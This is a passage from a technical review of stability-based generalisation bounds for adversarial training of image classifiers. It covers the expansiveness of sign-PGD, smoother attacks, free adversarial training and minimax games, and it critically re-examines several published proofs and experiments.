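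The swap proof shows that the expected gap in ℓ_J is at most the uniform stability ρ measured with ℓ_J. The training attack π affects the argument stability δ, which is how far apart the parameters of two runs end up, while the evaluation attack J affects how much a given distance between parameters can change the measured loss.

### Expansiveness and the sign function

The expansiveness of an attack map is the largest ratio of the change in the perturbed input to the change in the parameters, taken over parameter changes larger than a cut-off c:

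$$q_c(J)=\sup_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;y,\theta)-J(x;y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}$$

With c = 0, this is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of J in θ, which is infinite for any attack that is discontinuous in θ. A positive cut-off c keeps the ratio finite. Tian and Mao justify the cut-off by saying extremely small changes do not arise in practice.

The earlier one-parameter regression example, with x = y = 1 and ε = 0.5, shows the effect of the sign function. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is 2θ(θ − 1), which is negative just below θ = 1 and positive just above it. One sign step of size 0.5 therefore moves the input to 0.5 at θ = 0.999 and to 1.5 at θ = 1.001. The parameters differ by 0.002 and the perturbed inputs by 1, a ratio of 500. Closer pairs of parameters on either side of θ = 1 give larger ratios, and q_c = 1/c.

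If the attack uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, with the same step size, it returns about 0.999 and 1.001, and the ratio is only 1. But this attack hardly perturbs the input, whereas 0.5 and 1.5 are the exact worst inputs for these two models. The output of any attack that finds the worst input in this example must jump at θ = 1.

For multi-step PGD, Tian and Mao bound the expansiveness by following the attack from step to step. Let s be the attack's step size, k its number of steps, and a the Lipschitz constant of the function that it applies to the gradient. Let H limit how fast the gradient in the input changes with the input. For a twice-differentiable loss, the constant L_z from the previous section also limits how fast this gradient changes with θ. At each attack step, the different parameters push the two perturbed inputs apart by at most saL_z‖θ − θ′‖, and any earlier difference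 between the inputs grows by a factor of at most 1 + saH. The projection back into the ball never increases the distance. Summing over k steps gives

$$q_c \le \min\Big\{\frac{L_z}{H}\big[(1+saH)^k-1\big],\ \frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt d}{c}\Big\}$$

where d is the number of input coordinates. The second bound holds for every attack, because two points in the ℓ∞ ball are at most 2ε√d apart in Euclidean distance. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this distance is about 3.5.

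The sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so only the second bound applies to it. Tian and Mao compare it with the smooth function tanh(γg), which approaches the sign of g as γ grows and whose Lipschitz constant is γ. With ten steps of size 2/255 and L_z = H = 1, the first bound is:

| Function of the gradient g | a | First bound on q_c |
|---|---|---|
| g (raw gradient) | 1 | 0.08 |
| tanh(g) | 1 | 0.08 |
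| tanh(10g) | 10 | 1.1 |
| tanh(100g) | 100 | about 330 |
| tanh(100,000g) | 100,000 | about 10²⁹ |
| sign(g) | infinite | infinite |

According to Tian and Mao, most theoretical work on PGD analyses the raw-gradient version, which removes the feature that they consider most important.

### The evaluation attack in the bound

Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the standard loss in the input. A change in the parameters affects the measured loss directly, at a rate of at most L, and also through the perturbed input, at a rate of at most M·q. Tian and Mao obtain, for any cut-off c*,

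$$\rho \le \big(L+M\,q_{c^*}(J)\big)\,\delta + 2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,M\,Q(c^*)$$

Here Q(c*) is the probability that the two runs end less than c* apart. The expansiveness q does not cover runs this close, so the last term uses the largest possible difference between their perturbed inputs. Lowering c* makes such runs rarer but can raise q.

If J is Lipschitz in θ, setting c* = 0 removes the last term, and ρ is proportional to δ. For an evaluation by sign-PGD this choice makes q infinite. Tian and Mao instead choose c* = B/√n, where B is the largest possible distance between the final parameters. If δ is of order 1/n, the first term then vanishes as n grows, but the last one approaches

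$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{B}\Big)\,2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,M$$

As δ goes to zero, this tends to about 3.5M for CIFAR-10. Tian and Mao acknowledge that the gap may still vanish, but they see the constant as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty, in which a more stable training algorithm makes the ε√d term larger.

That interpretation is mistaken. If δ = 0, the two runs always return the same parameters, J returns the same perturbed input for both, and ρ = 0. The bound still gives 3.5M because it counts identical runs among the close ones. Only runs that are close but not identical need to be counted, and these can only occur after SGD has drawn the differing example. With one example per step, the probability that SGD has drawn it is at most T/n, so for 1,000 steps on 50,000 examples the last term is at most 0.07M. This correction stops helping after a full pass over the data, where the accounts disagree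 about what happens as n grows.

The bound also includes jumps that do not change the loss. In the regression example, the perturbed input jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at θ = 1, but both inputs have the same loss there. For an exact attack, the measured loss is h, which is L-Lipschitz, so ρ ≤ Lδ however expansive the attack is. An inexact evaluation attack adds only its shortfall to this bound, where the shortfall is the largest amount by which the loss it reaches falls below the true maximum. This follows because ℓ_J(θ) ≤ h(θ) ≤ h(θ′) + L‖θ − θ′‖, and h(θ′) exceeds ℓ_J(θ′) by at most the shortfall. A stronger evaluation attack therefore gives a tighter guarantee, even if its perturbed inputs jump more.

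### The training attack in the bound

For the distance dₜ between two runs, the proof of Tian and Mao gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1}\le\big(1+\alpha\beta+\alpha L_z\,q_c(\pi)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,d_t+\frac{2\alpha L}{n}$$

The last term covers steps on the differing example, as in ordinary training. On a shared example, the standard loss can increase the distance between the two models by up to αβ times its current value. The attack can increase it further because it may return different perturbed inputs for the two models. These inputs differ by at most q_c(π)·dₜ, which adds at most L_z·q_c(π)·dₜ to the difference between the models' gradients.

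In the analysis of Xiao and colleagues, a shared example adds a fixed αη to the distance even when the two models are identical. In this analysis, the attack can only magnify a difference that already exists. Every term in the final bound therefore carries a factor of 1/n. Tian and Mao assume α ≤ 1/β, replace α by this maximum and add up the steps:

$$\delta\le\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}g^{\,t}$$

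The growth factor g depends on the shape of the standard loss in θ:

| Standard loss | Growth factor g per step |
|---|---|
| Not convex | 2 + L_z q_c(π)/β |
| Convex | 1 + L_z q_c(π)/β |
| Strongly convex with constant λ | 1 − λ/(2β) + L_z q_c(π)/β |

For a strongly convex loss, the shrinking can outweigh the effect of the attack. If q_c(π) < λ/(2L_z), then g is below 1 and

$$\delta\le\frac{4L}{n\,(\lambda-2L_z q_c(\pi))}$$

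for any number of steps. Without an attack this is 4L/(nλ), twice the bound of Hardt and colleagues.

In the other two cases, the bound grows exponentially with T once g exceeds 1. With g = 1.1, the sum passes 150,000 by T = 100. For L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, this makes the bound on δ about 6 after roughly a quarter of a pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The non-convex version has g = 2 even without an attack, and with the same constants its bound exceeds 1 after 14 steps. Hardt and colleagues' non-convex bound avoids this by using shrinking step sizes.

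Much of the growth comes from replacing α by 1/β. With α = 0.01 and L_z q_c(π) = 0.1, the convex recursion multiplies the distance by only 1.001 per step, and the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.0007, compared with 0.0004 for ordinary training. The approach can therefore give a useful bound for an attack about as smooth as raw-gradient PGD. For tanh(10g), with the constants used above, the bound exceeds 2 after 1,000 steps. Yet Tian and Mao's experiments found no robust overfitting after training with this attack for 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps.

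### How the cut-off depends on the run

In the theorem for non-convex losses, the bound holds for some constant c > 0. In the appendix, Tian and Mao take c to be the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs over all steps and all sequences of random draws. They say this choice may be too pessimistic but is sufficient for the 1/n rate.

This c can vary with the length of the run and the size of the dataset. A longer run can only lower the minimum, and a larger dataset tends to lower it too because it allows more sequences of draws. The definition of δ also covers neighbouring datasets in which the replacement example is almost identical to the original, so the two runs barely separate when SGD first draws that example. The proof does not give a positive lower bound on c that holds for all n, T and pairs of datasets.

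This doesn't matter for an attack that is Lipschitz in θ, because q_c stays bounded as c shrinks, but q_c can grow like 1/c for an attack that jumps as θ changes. If c shrank like 1/n, the attack's part of g would then grow in proportion to n, and two steps of growth would more than cancel the factor 1/n in front of the sum. The 1/n rate for training with sign-PGD therefore also requires c to stay away from zero.

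Even with a fixed c, the bound has an advantage for a jumping attack only before the two runs separate, when identical models receive identical perturbed inputs. Once they have separated, if q_c equals 2ε√d/c and the runs are at least c apart, then q_c·dₜ is at least 2ε√d. The attack then contributes at least 2αL_zε√d per step, which is the fixed push of Xiao and colleagues expressed in Euclidean distance.

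Tian and Mao also state that the bound can vanish for a jumping evaluation attack if the mean squared distance between the runs shrinks like n⁻ᵃ for some a > 2. Their proof sets the cut-off c* to the mean distance minus a quantity of order n⁻ᵇ, with b between 1 and a/2. But the mean distance is at most the square root of the mean squared distance, which is of order n^(−a/2) and so smaller than n⁻ᵇ for large n. This makes c* negative, so it excludes nothing and the expansiveness of sign-PGD is infinite again. The proof therefore does not establish the result for such attacks.

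### Training with smoother attacks

The main experiments test the role of the sign function. Tian and Mao trained networks with tanh-PGD, for γ between 1 and 100,000, and with raw-gradient PGD. They used a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with ε = 8/255, ten attack steps and the 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues. They measured errors on unperturbed images, on images perturbed by the training attack, and on images perturbed by sign-PGD.

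Lowering γ narrowed the gap between training and test error on all three measures. On CIFAR-10, training with γ = 100,000 reproduced robust overfitting, and test error under the training attack started to rise after the first learning-rate drop. This rise did not occur with γ = 10. With raw-gradient PGD, the gaps stayed small throughout training. These results agree with the predicted effect of expansiveness and show that the choice of attack affects the gaps even at a fixed radius.

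The networks with smaller gaps were also less robust. Those trained with a low γ or with raw gradients had high error under sign-PGD even on their training images, so their error on test images could not be much higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can appear robust because the attack is too weak, so low error under tanh-PGD does not show that these networks are robust.

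The experiments also changed the size of the perturbations. Tian and Mao used the same step size, 2/255 on CIFAR-10, for the sign, tanh and raw-gradient versions. If the loss has a gradient of 0.01 with respect to some colour value, sign-PGD moves that value to the edge of the ball in four steps. Ten steps with tanh(10g) move it a quarter of the way, and ten raw-gradient steps 1/40 of the way. Making the attack smoother therefore also brings adversarial training closer to ordinary training.

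Error on unperturbed test images fell as γ decreased, and Tian and Mao suggest that the known trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy may be a side effect of sign-PGD. But the improvement could also have come from training on images closer to the originals, which one would expect to have the same effect.

Raw-gradient attacks are not necessarily weak. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) tuned each attack's step size by grid search and then attacked an already robust ResNet-18. In the early steps, raw-gradient attacks lowered the network's accuracy more than sign-PGD did, even though only sign-PGD had the advantage of a random starting point. Raw-gradient PGD may therefore have been weak in Tian and Mao's experiments partly because its steps were small. With tuned steps, it could be a serious alternative to sign-PGD for adversarial training, but *Rethinking PGD Attack* compares the two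 only as attacks on a network that has already been trained.

### Other members of the PGD family

For a linear loss, the sign step is the best step within an ℓ∞ ball, as with FGSM. Tian and Mao replace this ball with an ℓp ball, which gives the family

$$G_p(g)=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For p = ∞ this is the sign function, and for p = 2 it is the gradient scaled to length 1. For p = 1 the step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. In every case the attack still projects the result into the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

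Larger values of p tended to give larger generalisation gaps. On CIFAR-10, nearly all attacks with p ≥ 1.3 led to gaps above 30 percentage points, and test error rose late in training for p = 2 and p = 6. With p = 1, the networks generalised well. Sign-PGD was again the strongest attack.

Tian and Mao explain the trend with a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of G_p. Consider gradients whose coordinates all equal r or −r, and flip the sign of m coordinates. The gradient changes by 2r√m, while G_p changes by 2√m/d^(1/p). The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

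$$\frac{1}{r\,d^{1/p}}$$

which rises with p. From p = 1 to p = ∞ it increases by a factor of d, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

However, the bound on expansiveness depends on the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the attack's step size, and Tian and Mao scaled the steps so that the ℓp balls all had the same volume, which requires much larger steps for small p. After this scaling, the lower bound for p = ∞ is only about 2.7 times that for p = 1. The lower bound also does not account for the main source of jumps at p = 1. When two coordinates tie for the largest gradient, an arbitrarily small change in θ can switch the attack from one to the other, so G₁ has no finite Lipschitz constant either.

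The size of the perturbation explains the result at p = 1 more simply. With matched volumes, each step has length 8.9, and the projection cuts it to 8/255. Ten steps can therefore change at most ten of an image's 3,072 colour values and move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.10, compared with 1.74 for an attack that changes every value by 8/255. Tian and Mao could answer that smaller perturbations also reduce expansiveness at a fixed cut-off c, since the jumps are smaller. But then the bound of Xiao and colleagues also explains the result, if one replaces ε with the size of the perturbations the attack actually produces.

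Comparing G₂ with the raw gradient is more informative because the two differ only in scaling. Training with G₂ showed robust overfitting and training with the raw gradient did not, so robust overfitting does not require the sign function. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length keeps the perturbation large even when the model fits an image well and the gradient is small. It also makes the attack more expansive, because a small gradient can change direction easily. The result is compatible with both explanations.

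### Do inexact attacks make training less stable?

Xing et al. and Xiao et al. predict the opposite for weak attacks. Let Δ be the largest distance between the input that the training attack returns and the nearest exact worst input. For an inexact attack, Xing et al. add a term of order L_zΔΣαₜ to their convex bound on δ and replace L with L + L_zΔ in their non-convex bound. Xiao et al. replace ε with ε + Δ in their convex bound.

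Xiao and colleagues conclude that weak attacks lead to worse generalisation, and say this also happens in practice. They point out that Δ is at most 2ε, so the bound can at most triple and its order stays the same. They suggest that their smoothness assumptions, or uniform stability itself, may be too weak to distinguish between attacks.

The Δ in their bound is unnecessary. If two runs drew the same example and both used the first run's perturbed input, the update could not increase the distance between them when α ≤ 1/β, because the standard loss is smooth and convex. The second run actually uses its own perturbed input, which changes its update by at most 2αL_zε because both inputs lie within ε of the original. This argument does not require either input to be the worst one. Tian and Mao likewise observe that approximate smoothness holds with η = 2L_zε for any attack map.

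Xing and colleagues' extra term is harder to remove. With an exact attack, the convexity of h limits the growth from gradient jumps to order √T. An inexact attack may give an update that is not the gradient of any convex function, so it can push the runs directly apart at every step. With L = L_z = 1, α = 0.01, T = 1,000 and Δ = 8/255, the attack-error term and the √T term are both about 0.3, ignoring constants. In longer runs, the attack-error term is the larger of the two.

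Xing and colleagues tested this in a simulated linear regression. They calculated the exact attack, added random noise to it and projected the result back into the ball. The table gives means over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| ε | Typical size of the noise | Robust generalisation gap | Adversarial test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0854 (0.1838) | 4.5914 (0.0134) |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0877 (0.1833) | 4.5950 (0.0157) |
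| 0.4 | 0 | 0.0631 (0.1998) | 4.9294 (0.0096) |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0681 (0.1977) | 4.9399 (0.0175) |

They report that the inexact attack increases the gap, but the table does not support this. At ε = 0.2 the difference is 0.0023. If the runs were independent, its standard error would be about 0.026, more than ten times as large. The comparison could be more precise if both attacks used the same simulated datasets, but checking this would require the spread of the paired differences. The increase in test loss at ε = 0.4 is clear, at about five standard errors. So inexact attacks make the trained model worse here, but perhaps without making training less stable.

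Xing and colleagues compared neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and with five-step PGD, using Euclidean perturbations with ε between 0.25 and 4. Among models with similar robust training accuracy, between 70% and 80%, the generalisation gap could be much larger with the one-step attack than with PGD.

This comparison has two problems. It tests each model against its own training attack, so the two gaps measure different things. It also matches the models by training accuracy, which allows ε to differ between them. A weaker attack generally needs a larger ε to bring training accuracy down to the same level, and a larger ε can widen the gap by itself.

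### Can accuracy be separated from smoothness?

The existing experiments do not separate the effect of an attack's smoothness from the effect of its strength. In Tian and Mao's experiments, the smoother attacks were also less accurate and produced smaller perturbations. The narrower generalisation gaps show that a weaker training attack need not widen the gap, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues infer from their bound, but they do not show that smoothness was the reason.

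The regression simulation comes closest to changing only the attack's accuracy. The added noise makes the attack less accurate without removing its jumps, and two runs with the same random seed receive the same noise. The noise had no detectable effect on the gap. However, these errors are random, whereas a one-step attack can miss the worst input in the same way each time.

The one-step comparison is, if anything, weak evidence against expansiveness. Tian and Mao's bound allows more expansiveness when an attack takes more steps of the same size, but the five-step attack had the smaller gap. The evidence is weak because the radii and the evaluation attacks also differed.

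An attack's accuracy and smoothness may also be hard to separate in principle. *WITCHcraft* (2019) describes the success of signed gradients as a long-standing puzzle, and suggests that their strong fluctuations help an attack escape poor solutions where the gradient is small. If so, the same fluctuations could make an attack both more accurate and more expansive. Where the exact worst input jumps, as in the regression example, an attack cannot both follow it closely and stay smooth.

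A fairer test would compare a sign attack with a smoother attack, with their steps tuned so that both raise the training loss equally using perturbations of the same Euclidean size. The experimenter would then train one network with each attack and evaluate both networks against the same strong attack. If the smoother attack still gave a smaller generalisation gap without a higher test error, that would be good evidence for Tian and Mao's account. Recording the distance between pairs of runs on neighbouring datasets would also show whether the smoother attack made training more stable.

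## The view that the order of attack and model updates matters

PGD training finishes its attack on a batch before it updates the model. According to the fourth account, this order causes part of the instability. The account treats adversarial training as a game in which the model lowers the loss and the attacker raises it. The attacker can either find its best move before every model update (full maximisation) or take one gradient step at the same time as the model (simultaneous updates). On this view, simultaneous updates generalise better.

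### When the adversarial loss is smooth

Full maximisation causes no gradient jumps if the standard loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least some μ > 0. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that the adversarial loss h is then smooth.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for the parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The loss at θ₂ is strongly concave with its maximum at x₂, so its gradient at x₁ points back towards x₂:

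$$\langle\nabla_x\ell(\theta_2;x_1),\,x_2-x_1\rangle \ge \mu\|x_1-x_2\|^2$$

At θ₁ the worst input is x₁, so moving towards x₂ cannot raise the loss, and the same inner product with θ₁ in place of θ₂ is at most zero. Subtract it from the left-hand side. The gradient in x changes by at most L_z times the change in θ, which gives

$$\mu\|x_1-x_2\|^2 \le L_z\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|\,\|x_1-x_2\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|x_1-x_2\|\le\frac{L_z}{\mu}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

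The worst input therefore moves gradually. Using this bound on ‖x₁ − x₂‖ in place of 2ε in the proof of approximate smoothness gives

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\|\le\Big(\beta+\frac{L_z^2}{\mu}\Big)\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

Hardt and colleagues' bounds then apply to h with this larger smoothness constant. With β = L_z = 1 and μ = 0.1, the constant is 11, and the largest non-expansive step size falls from 2 to 0.18.

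When an attacker chooses u between −ε and ε to maximise the loss θu − μu²/2, the maximum is θ²/(2μ) for |θ| ≤ με and linear in θ with slope ±ε outside that range. Its slope rises from −ε to ε over an interval of width 2με, which narrows as μ shrinks. At μ = 0, the maximum is ε|θ|, and its slope jumps from −ε to ε at θ = 0.

Real models do not meet the strong concavity condition. The loss of a linear classifier does not change when the input moves perpendicular to θ, so it cannot be strongly concave in the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so the usual cross-entropy loss is convex on each linear region, whereas the proof requires strong concavity. Sinha and colleagues note that the inner problem is generally not concave and prove that finding the worst input for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

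Sinha and colleagues get around this by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty. In the Euclidean case, they maximise ℓ(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² over x′. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most H times the change in the input, a penalty with γ > H makes this objective strongly concave in x′, with constant γ − H. The penalty also weakens the attack. If M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input, the penalised attack moves an input by at most M/γ, so requiring γ > H limits how far the attack can reach. They claim only small to moderate robustness for their method, which also needs smooth activation functions in place of ReLU.

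### Simultaneous updates against full maximisation

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, study games in which a model θ faces a single opponent v that all the training examples share. The loss on example z is f(θ, v; z), and the training risk is the maximum over v of the average loss. They compare two algorithms:

- Full maximisation finds the best v for the current θ, then takes one gradient step on θ.
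- Simultaneous updates take one descent step on θ and one ascent step on v, both from the current pair.

Let L̄ and β̄ be the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of f in θ and v jointly, with L still the Lipschitz constant in θ alone. How the algorithms compare depends on the shape of f.

If f is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in v, both with constant μ, the generalisation gap is at most 2L²/(μn) for full maximisation and 2L̄L/((μ − αβ̄²/2)n) for simultaneous updates. Farnia and Ozdaglar call these bounds similar, though the bound for full maximisation is smaller because L̄ is at least L.

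If f is only convex in θ and concave in v, simultaneous updates can be much worse. Their example is f = θᵀ(z − v). On a shared training example, the differences between two runs change according to Δθ ← Δθ + αΔv and Δv ← Δv − αΔθ. Each such update rotates the pair (Δθ, Δv) and stretches it by √(1 + α²). In a simulation with 1,000 examples and α = 0.02, the gap grew exponentially for about 15,000 steps, until the variables reached the edge of the allowed region. Stretching alone would multiply the gap by a factor of 20 over that period.

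The theorem behind the paper's title drops convexity in θ but keeps strong concavity in v. The model's step sizes are c/t, and the opponent's are r² times as large, with r between 1 and β̄/μ. Both bounds are then of order T^(a/(a+1))/n, with

$$a=(r+1)\,\bar\beta c\ \text{ for simultaneous updates},\qquad a=\Big(\frac{\bar\beta}{2\mu}+1\Big)\bar\beta c\ \text{ for full maximisation.}$$

Simultaneous updates have the smaller exponent on T when r < β̄/(2μ), which no allowed r satisfies if β̄/μ is 2 or less. Under full maximisation, the opponent's best reply can move up to β̄/μ times as far as θ, which makes the maximised loss more curved, whereas the opponent's step size limits its movement under simultaneous updates. For β̄/μ = 10, β̄c = 1, r = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 78,000, the bounds are 0.04 for simultaneous updates and 0.31 for full maximisation, ignoring constant factors.

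When the loss is not concave in v, which is the case closest to neural networks, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove a bound of order T^(β̄c/(β̄c+1))/n for simultaneous updates. They prove no bound for full maximisation, because the maximised loss may not be smooth. The lack of a bound does not show that full maximisation is unstable, and Xing and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues later proved bounds for exact attacks in the non-convex case.

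Their deep-learning experiments use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces synthetic images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. With one maximisation step per minimisation step, the training and test risks stayed close on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. With 100 maximisation steps at five times the learning rate, a considerable gap opened after 30,000 iterations. The experiment does not isolate the effect of update order, because the discriminator in the second setup also received 100 times as many updates and so had far more opportunity to fit the training images.

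### Stochastic methods with small steps

The exponential growth in the convex–concave case comes from the constant step size. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, show that simultaneous SGD is stable in this case if the steps are small enough. With α = 1/√T, the stretching factor (1 + α²β̄²)^(T/2) stays below a constant, and the argument stability of the pair (θ, v) is of order √T/n + 1/√n. For nonsmooth losses, they obtain the bound 4αG(√T + T/n), where G bounds the gradients in θ and in v, which has the same form as Bassily and colleagues' bound for ordinary training.

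Each bound gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, after about n steps in the smooth case and about n² in the non-smooth case. This measure of risk does not let either player adapt to the particular model that training produced. A real attacker would adapt, and in that case their theorem multiplies the stability bound by a factor of order β̄/μ, so it again requires strong concavity.

Lei and colleagues also cover alternating updates, in which the model updates first and the opponent then updates using the new parameters. For smooth games without convexity or concavity, the bound is again of order T^(β̄c/(β̄c+1))/n. The favourable rate therefore depends on the opponent taking a small step instead of maximising fully, not on the two players updating simultaneously.

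### Is adversarial training the same kind of game?

Xing and colleagues object that the games studied for generative models differ from adversarial training. The main difference is what the attacker controls. In a GAN, a single opponent is used for all the data and persists throughout training, so it stores information about examples the model was trained on earlier. In PGD training, each example has its own perturbation, which the attack recomputes every time the example is used. Two runs can then differ only through θ. Farnia and Ozdaglar analyse a mechanism in which differences between models and differences between opponents increase each other over the whole run, and this has no direct counterpart in PGD training.

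Lei and colleagues object that Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof treats the maximum of the average loss as the average of the separate maxima. These can differ when all examples share one opponent. For example, if the loss is vz, the opponent chooses v between −1 and 1, and the two examples are z = 1 and z = −1, then the average loss is zero for every v, but the maximum loss on each example alone is 1. The objection is correct for GANs, but in adversarial training the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for every example, so the two quantities are equal.

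Wang and colleagues describe Farnia and Ozdaglar's analysis as assuming a strongly concave inner problem. The comparison with full maximisation does assume this, but the bound for simultaneous updates alone does not. However, that bound assumes plain gradient ascent with shrinking steps, whereas PGD takes steps of constant size based on the sign of the gradient. Applying the idea to adversarial training requires a new proof and an algorithm that updates the perturbations and the model together.

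### Free adversarial training

Such an algorithm already existed for a different purpose. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, wanted to avoid the cost of multi-step attacks. Their method, free adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch, and start from the perturbations u left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one backward pass through the network at the perturbed inputs. This gives the gradient in θ and the gradient in the input together.
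3. Update the parameters and the perturbations with these gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x+u,y),\qquad u\leftarrow\Pi\big(u+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+u,y))\big)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m updates, then draw the next batch.

Free training divides the number of passes over the data by m, so the number of model updates stays the same. Training with k-step PGD needs k + 1 backward passes per model update, while free training needs one. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Training with 7-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that free training is still slow compared with ordinary training. Researchers still use free training as a baseline, as in *SORA* (2026).

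When Shafahi and colleagues repeated each batch m times in ordinary training, without any attack, validation accuracy fell slightly for small m and drastically for large m.

### The bounds for free and standard adversarial training

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, prove stability bounds for both methods without assuming convexity or concavity. They analyse a version of free training that draws new random perturbations for each batch. The loss lies between 0 and 1, the perturbation ball is Euclidean, and b is the batch size. For standard adversarial training with an exact attack and steps αₜ ≤ c/t, the gap is at most

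$$\frac bn\Big(1+\frac{1}{\bar\beta c}\Big)\Big(\frac{2Lc}{b}\,(\varepsilon\bar\beta n+\bar L)\Big)^{\frac{1}{\bar\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\bar\beta c}{\bar\beta c+1}}$$

For free training, let s be the length of each attack step, and assume that the gradient in the input never gets shorter than 1/ψ. With model steps of at most c/(mt) on the t-th batch, the gap is at most

$$\frac bn\Big(1+\frac1\Lambda\Big)\Big(\frac{2\bar LL\Lambda}{b\bar\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{\Lambda+1}}\Big(\frac Tm\Big)^{\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+1}},\qquad \Lambda=\bar\beta c\Big(1+\frac{\bar\beta c}{m}+s\psi\bar\beta\Big)^{m-1}$$

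If T grows in proportion to n, the first bound stays constant and the second shrinks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that free training can generalise better because it updates the attack and the model together.

The theorems do not show that this is the reason. In the proof for the exact attack, the worst input may jump, which adds a constant term at every step, as in the approximate-smoothness analysis of Xiao and colleagues. The input produced by a few attack steps cannot jump if the gradients have at least a minimum length. Tian and Mao rely on this property, which does not require simultaneous updates. Cheng and colleagues' third theorem confirms this, because it covers fast adversarial training, which takes one attack step from a random start and then updates the model. Its bound has the same form but replaces Λ with β̄c(1 + sψβ̄), which is smaller for m ≥ 3.

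The assumption about the gradient length rules out the jump in the earlier regression example, where the gradient with respect to the input is zero at an exact fit. This assumption would not be enough for the ℓ∞ ball, because a single coordinate of a long gradient can still change sign.

Cheng and colleagues measured gradient lengths of at least order 10⁻³ during free training, so ψ is around 1,000. With β̄ = c = 1, s = 128/255 and m = 4, Λ is about 130 million. The exponent Λ/(Λ + 1) is then practically 1, and the bound reduces to bT/(mn). This is just an upper bound on the probability that free training has drawn the differing example. The same argument gives bT/n for standard adversarial training, so the remaining advantage of free training is a factor of m, which comes from drawing fewer batches.

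### Smaller gaps and lower training accuracy

Cheng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2 perturbations. The first row is for standard adversarial training with a 10-step attack.

| Training method | ℓ∞ train | ℓ∞ test | ℓ∞ gap | ℓ2 train | ℓ2 test | ℓ2 gap |
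|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 34.4 |
| Fast | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 89.7 | 59.7 | 30.0 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 89.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 86.4 | 66.0 | 20.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 8.9 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 6.9 |

Free training has much smaller generalisation gaps than standard training, mostly because it fits the training data less well. With m = 8, its ℓ∞ gap is 44.0 points smaller. Lower training accuracy accounts for 39.5 of those points and higher test accuracy for 4.5. Under ℓ2 perturbations, test accuracy does not improve. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ perturbations, the gap falls from 75.7 to 11.8 points, while test accuracy rises only from 20.3% to 24.9%.

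A weaker fit is consistent with stability as the explanation, because the swap proof shows that a method that barely fits its examples is stable on average. But then training for less time should have the same effect. The standard models in the table trained for the full 200 epochs, well into robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% with early stopping, using a similar network and the same ℓ∞ radius. The two experiments differ in other details, but free training's 4.5-point gain appears to be no larger than the gain from early stopping.

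The results for different m also suggest that the generalisation gap depends on the amount of training rather than the order of updates. Fast training and free training with m = 2 both use weak attacks, but only free training updates the attack and the model together. Their ℓ2 gaps on CIFAR-10 are close, at 30.0 points for fast training and 27.4 for free training, and on CIFAR-100 free training has the larger gap, at 59.2 points against 50.7. The gap becomes small only as m increases. Cheng and colleagues read their theorem as predicting little change with m over a certain range. Between m = 4 and m = 10, however, the CIFAR-10 gaps fall by a factor of about 3, while the number of batches drawn in training falls by a factor of 2.5.

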